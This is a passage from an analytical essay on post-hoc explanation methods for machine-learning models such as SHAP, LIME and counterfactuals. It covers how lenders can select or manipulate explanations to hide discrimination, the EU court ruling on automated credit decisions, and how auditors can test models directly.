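On the COMPAS data, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. This pattern suggests that the methods were often measuring different things. For example, the linear model $f=2x_1+x_2$ has the gradient $(2,1)$ at the point $(1,5)$, which ranks the first feature higher. Gradient times input gives $(2,5)$, as do integrated gradients with a reference of zero, which ranks the second higher. The first feature has the greater effect per unit, while the second has contributed more to this output. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may lead the methods to produce "differently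 false explanations", but in this example neither explanation is false.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces such disagreements to interactions and dependence between features. Its theory covers methods, such as SHAP, that remove features from a model and measure the effect. It proposes dividing the data into regions where the methods agree, which in the lender's model means separating owners from renters. Among owners the output is $x_1$, so the partial dependence curve for gender rises from −1 to +1, and SHAP attributes the whole output to gender. Among renters the curve falls. The disagreement between the flat curve and the SHAP scores was a clue that the effect of gender depends on another feature. *XALIGN* (2026) likewise argues for using disagreement to learn about the model. But someone has to find the regions, and a model with many interactions may need too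 many for a person to review.

Disagreement can also be a warning of manipulation. If a biased classifier is disguised only against LIME, SHAP will still reveal the bias that LIME misses. The strength of this warning depends on how often the methods disagree about undisguised models. Suppose that 5% of lenders disguise their models and that every disguise makes the two methods disagree. If the methods also disagree about 80% of undisguised models, a disagreement raises the chance of a disguise only to about 6%. If they disagree about 10% of undisguised models, it rises to about 34%. An examiner should therefore compare methods that would normally agree, and use the same reference dataset for each.

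Most practitioners don't investigate disagreements this way. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. The participants often preferred a method for its theory or publication date, or chose the explanation that matched their intuition. One remarked that gradient times input treated only age and race as important, which might be a sign of biased data. An examiner should follow that up, but someone who prefers intuitive explanations may discard the explanation. The paper's much-quoted figure that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements by personal rules of thumb, or not at all, represents 12 of only 14 people who said they met the problem at work. The other two proposed measuring how faithful the explanations were.

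Developers can also remove disagreement between explanation methods without learning anything from it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. This may spare users some confusion, but agreement that a developer has trained into a model is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

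### Consistency checks among scientists

In *Living with Uncertainty*, the philosopher Uwe Peters (2024) defends the use of several methods in science. He is replying to Inkeri Koskinen, who argues that scientists cannot have well-founded trust in results from opaque AI systems, because nobody can take informed responsibility for how the systems work. Peters answers that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist can point to plaques on a brain scan and cite her training and record, but she can't be certain what caused her judgement. If trust required full transparency, nobody could trust her either.

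Peters concedes that no single explanation method is foolproof, and lists checks that developers can combine. They can see whether explanations stay similar across models trained on the same data, across different methods, and when they add noise to the input. They can also mask the highlighted features to see whether performance falls, change particular features to see whether the output changes, and test how sensitive the model is to small changes in those features. He thinks that together these checks can provide "strong validation", and that trust should come in degrees.

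His defence assumes that the people running the checks want to find mistakes and will report the checks that fail. This is reasonable for a research group that would be embarrassed by a false result, but not for a lender with a bias to hide.

It also assumes that the methods don't share faults, which can be false even when everyone is honest. All five attribution methods that Clark and colleagues tested highlighted watermarks, whether or not the network had learned to use them. A scientist who compared the five maps would have become more confident that the network relied on the watermark, even though the maps did not support that conclusion. Peters's masking test is more useful here, because it runs the network instead of computing another attribution. If the scientist covers the watermark with ordinary background and the network's accuracy stays the same, she has good reason to doubt all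 five maps.

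## Who produces the explanation and who has to rely on it

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) accept post-hoc explanations in cooperative contexts, where the producer and the recipient share the same interests, as when an engineer debugs her own company's model. But they reject them in adversarial contexts, where the two have opposed interests, as when a bank explains a refusal to a customer who may contest it.

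The customer needs a true explanation so that she can challenge the decision or do better next time, but the bank is better off with one she can't use against it. Bordt and colleagues point out that people trust human experts partly because they deal with them repeatedly, and an expert who gives bad explanations loses that trust. A loan applicant may get only one explanation from the bank, and she has no way to test it.

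This conflict matters more because a complicated model's decision generally has no single correct explanation, so a bank can choose among correct explanations without tampering with anything. The reply that an explanation is only a partial description doesn't help the customer here, because the bank can pick the aspect that suits it and truthfully call the description correct.

### Four choices that need no tampering

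Bordt and colleagues identify four choices through which a producer can influence an explanation: the method, its settings, the model and the reference dataset.

In one experiment, four explanation methods were applied to the same model's prediction for one person in the Adult census data. The model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. SHAP gave a high score to the person's age, while DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, ranked capital gains highest. A company that disliked one of these explanations could switch methods.

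The producer can also influence an explanation by choosing the method's settings. LIME's scores depend on the width of the neighbourhood and the number of altered copies, and a counterfactual depends on the distance measure. On the German Credit data, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for every applicant. So high a number is not very surprising, because the dataset's 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and many of the counterfactuals may differ only slightly. A bank therefore has many to choose from, but this result doesn't show how many would hide anything.

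*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, compares programs that generate counterfactual explanations, using a refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One program changed a single one of the applicant's 14 entries, and another changed all 14, including sex. A lender could therefore get any feature into the explanation by switching programs. The paper also cites tests on other datasets in which particular features could be included or left out. Some programs give different results each time, so a lender can rerun the same one until it gets an explanation it likes. One program, DiCE, accepts a list of the features that may appear, so a lender can keep gender out of every counterfactual by leaving it off the list.

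The choice of model can change the explanation even when the candidates make nearly the same predictions. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict whether a patient's diabetes would get worse. The models were correct on 71% and 74% of the test cases, respectively, and agreed on 94%. Even for patients on whom they agreed, the SHAP scores could be quite different. On breast cancer data, the scores of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same classifier trained on random labels, so a patient could not have learned from them whether the model was any good.

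Counterfactuals also often fail when the model changes. For a typical German Credit applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another of similar accuracy. The experiment was simple, but its result should worry applicants who rely on a bank's explanation. If the bank replaces its model before they reapply, they may do exactly what the explanation recommended and still be refused.

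A review of the bank's code might uncover a classifier built to deceive LIME, but the four choices are harder to object to because every producer has to make them. An examiner would struggle to argue that a bank whose model predicts well should have used a different one.

### One refusal and four reference datasets

SHAP scores also depend on which people the bank compares an applicant with. Bordt and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up dataset of two groups, where changing the reference dataset shifts almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

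Suppose a bank lends to everyone in group 2, but in group 1 only to people with a high income. The groups are equal in size, and half of each has a high income. The bank's model returns 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. A woman in group 1 with a low income gets 0 and wants to know why.

If the bank compares her with group 1, the average output is 0.5. Revealing her group doesn't change it, because everyone in the dataset belongs to that group, but revealing her income lowers the expected output to 0. Income therefore scores −0.5 and group scores 0.

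If the bank compares her with everyone, the average output is 0.75. Revealing either her income or her group lowers the expected output to 0.5, and revealing the other then lowers it to 0. Each feature lowers it by 0.25 when revealed first and by 0.5 when revealed second, so each gets a score of −0.375, the average of the two changes.

The same calculation works for other reference datasets:

| Compared with | Average output | Score for income | Score for group |
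|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.50 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Everyone | 0.75 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Group 2 | 1.00 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Everyone with a low income | 0.50 | 0 | −0.5 |

The bank would prefer the top row, and the woman's lawyer would prefer one of the bottom two. All four rows are correct, but they answer different questions. The top row compares her with other members of group 1 and attributes her worse result to her income, while the bottom row compares her with other people with low incomes and attributes it to her group. Counterfactuals give the bank a similar choice, since either a high income or membership of group 2 would have got her the loan.

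Bordt and colleagues conclude that there is no objective reason to prefer one explanation over another, but this is true only when the explanation's purpose is unspecified. If the woman wants to know whether the bank discriminated against her, the explanation should compare her with people from a different group who have the same income, which gives the bottom row. But the bank usually decides which question the explanation answers, because it chooses the reference dataset, and she may never learn that it had a choice.

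### Fairwashing and other motives

The best-studied reason for choosing explanations selectively is to hide discrimination. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) call this fairwashing, which means promoting the false impression that a company's model is fair. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a woman a loan. The bank tells her that it would have approved her if she had an income above $3,000, had spent ten more years in her job and had asked for $100,000 less. It withholds a much simpler explanation, that it would have approved her if she were a man. A rule that banks must report the smallest change that would have led to approval would prevent this trick, but the bank would still decide how to measure the size of a change.

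Popoola and Sheppard call fairwashing a structural risk of all post-hoc explanations, not just an occasional attack. Someone has to choose the explanation, so the opportunity to fairwash always exists, but that doesn't show how often companies take it.

Goethals and colleagues group the motives into avoiding liability, promoting beliefs and making money. A carmaker may blame an accident on the other driver, even though its own software contributed. An organisation that wants stricter immigration rules may take a model that predicts how well immigrants integrate and report the role of language skills but not of government support. A recruitment site may tell a rejected candidate that she lacked Python skills and show her an advertisement for a Python course. In each case the explanation may be accurate. Goethals and colleagues' scenarios are hypothetical, and Martens and colleagues say researchers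 still need to measure how often such harms occur.

Sometimes the recipient has bad intentions. In another example from Martens and colleagues, a credit card company explains that it flagged a payment because the amount was a round number. A fraudster who reads this will steal $497 next time instead of $500. So a company may have a legitimate reason to withhold details, and it can be better to give them to an examiner who must keep them secret than to every customer.

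### Whether an examiner should ignore the explanations

Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that an examiner who can run the bank's model should ignore the bank's explanations. To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, she has to submit cases and look at the decisions. If she can do that, she can use her own dataset to test directly whether the model treats groups differently. They give the same advice to an examiner who can also read the code and the training data, because even with full access she could not tell which of several explanations is correct.

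They are mostly right about the bank's own explanations. Suppose that one bank in ten discriminates by gender, and that an honest bank's explanations omit gender 95% of the time. If discriminating banks choose explanations that omit it equally often, an explanation without gender is no evidence, and the chance that the bank discriminates is still 10%. Now suppose the examiner runs the method herself, with her own settings, and it misses discrimination 30% of the time. If gender doesn't appear, the chance that the bank discriminates falls to about 3%. An identical explanation is much better evidence when the bank did not select it.

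Bordt and colleagues accept that the examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, but the important point for them is that she designs and runs the tests. They therefore object to relying on an opponent's explanations, and an examiner can agree with them and still use SHAP herself.

An auditor may well need explanation methods, because she can test directly only what she has thought of testing, and twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations. If a lender accepts men who own their homes and women who rent, for example, SHAP would point her to gender, and she could then confirm the problem by changing the gender on some applications. Biecek and Samek want more methods for this kind of work. They think the field has concentrated on justifying decisions to users and has neglected the experts, including auditors, who question a model.

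Even an explanation from the bank can be a useful hint if it goes against the bank's interests. A bank has no reason to invent a dependence on gender, so an examiner who sees one should follow it up, although the model may be using gender only to cancel noise in another feature.

Applicants can't run the model, so without the bank's explanation they would usually have none. Bordt and colleagues conclude that local post-hoc explanations in adversarial contexts are "either trivial or harmful". This seems too harsh. The woman in group 1 would have got the loan with a high income, and knowing that helps her if she expects a pay rise. The explanation harms her only if she believes it is complete and gives up a good discrimination claim.

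But a bank can also manipulate the advice. Goethals and colleagues describe a company that tells the applicants it wants to ask for a slightly smaller loan, and tells the others to double their income or change their age. Every explanation could be true, and no applicant could detect the pattern from her own letter. The difference would be easy to see if many applicants pooled their letters or an examiner collected them. An examiner who ignored the explanations would miss the discrimination, because it is in the explanations themselves.

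### What European law gives the applicant

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how companies must explain automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight.

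The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that what the agency had told her was untrue. The information, including a score, showed very good credit, but the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The court asked whether she must be able to check the information, since the right to it would be useless if companies could supply whatever they liked. An expert it appointed wanted the agency to disclose her data, the formula and the value she received for each factor. The expert also wanted her to be able to check the answer against a list of scores that the agency had computed by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

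The Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a genuine right to an explanation of decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them. The right is mainly meant to let them contest the decision. A company cannot satisfy it by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the computation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

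According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. The press release does not specify which of the many possible changes a company should report. In the example of the two groups, the bank could truthfully report that a higher income would have helped. But it would also have to disclose that it used her group, so a convenient counterfactual should not be enough on its own.

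If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Under the GDPR, supervisory authorities can also demand any information they need for their work. So although the applicant can't run the model, the authority can examine more than the company's explanation. How well this protects her depends on whether the authority has the time and expertise.

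Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the GDPR contained no general right to an explanation and that the Court of Justice would have to settle what it did require. The ruling settles much of this for fully automated decisions. They also found no general duty to explain in a draft of the EU's AI Act, but Article 86 of the final Act lets people affected by certain high-risk systems obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that uses the system has to give the explanation, so the conflict of interest remains.

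### Fixed rules, direct tests and readable models

Producers gain their advantage by choosing how explanations are made, so one remedy is to take that choice away from them. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which method companies should use in which situation, and until then to make companies disclose their method and settings. Such a convention can be useful even if no method is uniquely correct, which is the objection Bordt and colleagues would raise. If a regulator required banks to compare each refused applicant with people of similar income, the bank in the example could no longer pick the top row of the table.

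A fixed rule works against selective banks, but it may help a bank that is willing to tamper with its model. If the bank knows in advance which method and settings it must use, it can build a model that hides its real behavior from them, as Slack and colleagues did for LIME and SHAP. Regulators could reduce this problem by letting the applicant ask her own "what if" questions. If the woman in group 1 could ask what would have happened had she belonged to group 2, the bank would have to admit the difference or lie. Lying would be risky, because anyone who compared her with low-income applicants in group 2 could expose it.

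Martens and colleagues support proposals to shift the burden of proof by requiring developers of explanation software to disclose its risks to regulators beforehand. This would help customers who currently have to judge the quality of explanations themselves. It would do less to stop a bank from using good software selectively.

Direct testing does not use explanations. Records of past decisions are the best material for it, because a bank can improve the approval rates in them only by treating real applicants differently or by falsifying the records. In the example, the records would show that the bank approved half of group 1 and all of group 2. An examiner needs about 1,600 decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller gap, such as 50% versus 45%, at the usual standard of statistical significance. She also has to rule out legitimate reasons for the gap, such as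 a difference in income.

Decisions alone can also hide unequal treatment. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their group. Both get the loan, but debt counts more heavily against one of them. An examiner who compared the decisions would find nothing wrong. But if she could submit invented applications, she could raise each applicant's debt until the model refused the loan, and see that it refuses one of them at a lower level of debt.

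Invented applications bring back the risk of manipulation, because a dishonest bank may recognise them or connect the examiner to a different model from the one it uses for customers. The examiner can mix in real past applications whose results she already knows, so that a substitute model would have to reproduce those decisions. This makes cheating harder, but it would not catch the lender in the segregated city who presents decisions based on race as decisions based on postcode. Bordt and colleagues do not settle how much an examiner can learn by running a model, and they warn that even with full access she may need considerable staff and money.

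The other alternative, proposed by Rudin, is to use an inherently interpretable model. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be less open to manipulation, but they knew of no research that tested this in an adversarial setting. Goethals and colleagues expected no manipulation problems with them and suggested the question for future research.

There is still a good reason to expect it. If a bank publishes a short scoring rule, an applicant can apply it to her own data and check whether the result matches the decision she got. She doesn't need access to the model, and the bank can't change the answer by picking another method or reference dataset. In the Austrian case, such a rule would have let the woman check whether a very good score was consistent with a refusal. The Court's objection to complex formulas also has less force against a rule short enough to follow.

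But the bank still chooses the rule. Suppose that 90% of group 2 and 10% of group 1 live in the north of the city, and that in each group, half the people in the north and half the people elsewhere have a high income. The bank replaces its old rule with one that approves anyone who lives in the north or has a high income. The new rule doesn't use group membership, but it approves 95% of group 2 and 55% of group 1, which is not much better than the original 100% and 50%. An examiner would still have to compare approval rates to see this, so a readable model makes direct testing easier but doesn't replace it.

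### Debugging, science and medicine

Having many explanations to choose from is an advantage when people cooperate. A developer looking for a fault can go through 100 counterfactuals and concentrate on the strangest. She gains nothing by picking a flattering one, because the fault would remain. But if she needs approval from her company's risk department by a deadline, she may gain from a flattering explanation, much as the bank may with its customer, even though she and the department work for the same company.

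An explanation can still be misread when the person producing it is cooperating with the person relying on it and has no motive to mislead. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses a disease from age, blood pressure and similar data. The explanation may point to age when the real cause is smoking, which the data don't record. Choosing a different explanation method wouldn't help, because the explanation can only include factors that are in the data.

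Bordt and colleagues also count scientific research as cooperative. A researcher does have some reason to publish the explanation that fits her hypothesis and leave out those that don't. But if she publishes her data and code, a rival can run the other explanation methods and report the results. This check, which a bank's customers can't make, probably protects science more than scientists' good intentions do.

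Bordt and colleagues count medicine among the cooperative cases only "to a degree". A company building a program to detect skin cancer wants doctors to find it helpful, so it has good reason to give them informative explanations. But Goethals and colleagues point out that interests in health care can also diverge. A clinic may earn more from an expensive treatment, while an insurer would prefer a cheap one, and each could select explanations that favour its choice.

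The interests can also change after the doctor has used the explanation. Suppose the program misses a tumour and the patient sues. The manufacturer would benefit from an explanation that attributes the error to a poor photograph, and the hospital from one that attributes it to the program. Each can compute a new explanation with whatever method and settings suit it. A hospital that wants to settle such disputes fairly should save the photograph, the model version, and the explanation the doctor saw with its settings, before anyone knows how the case will turn out.
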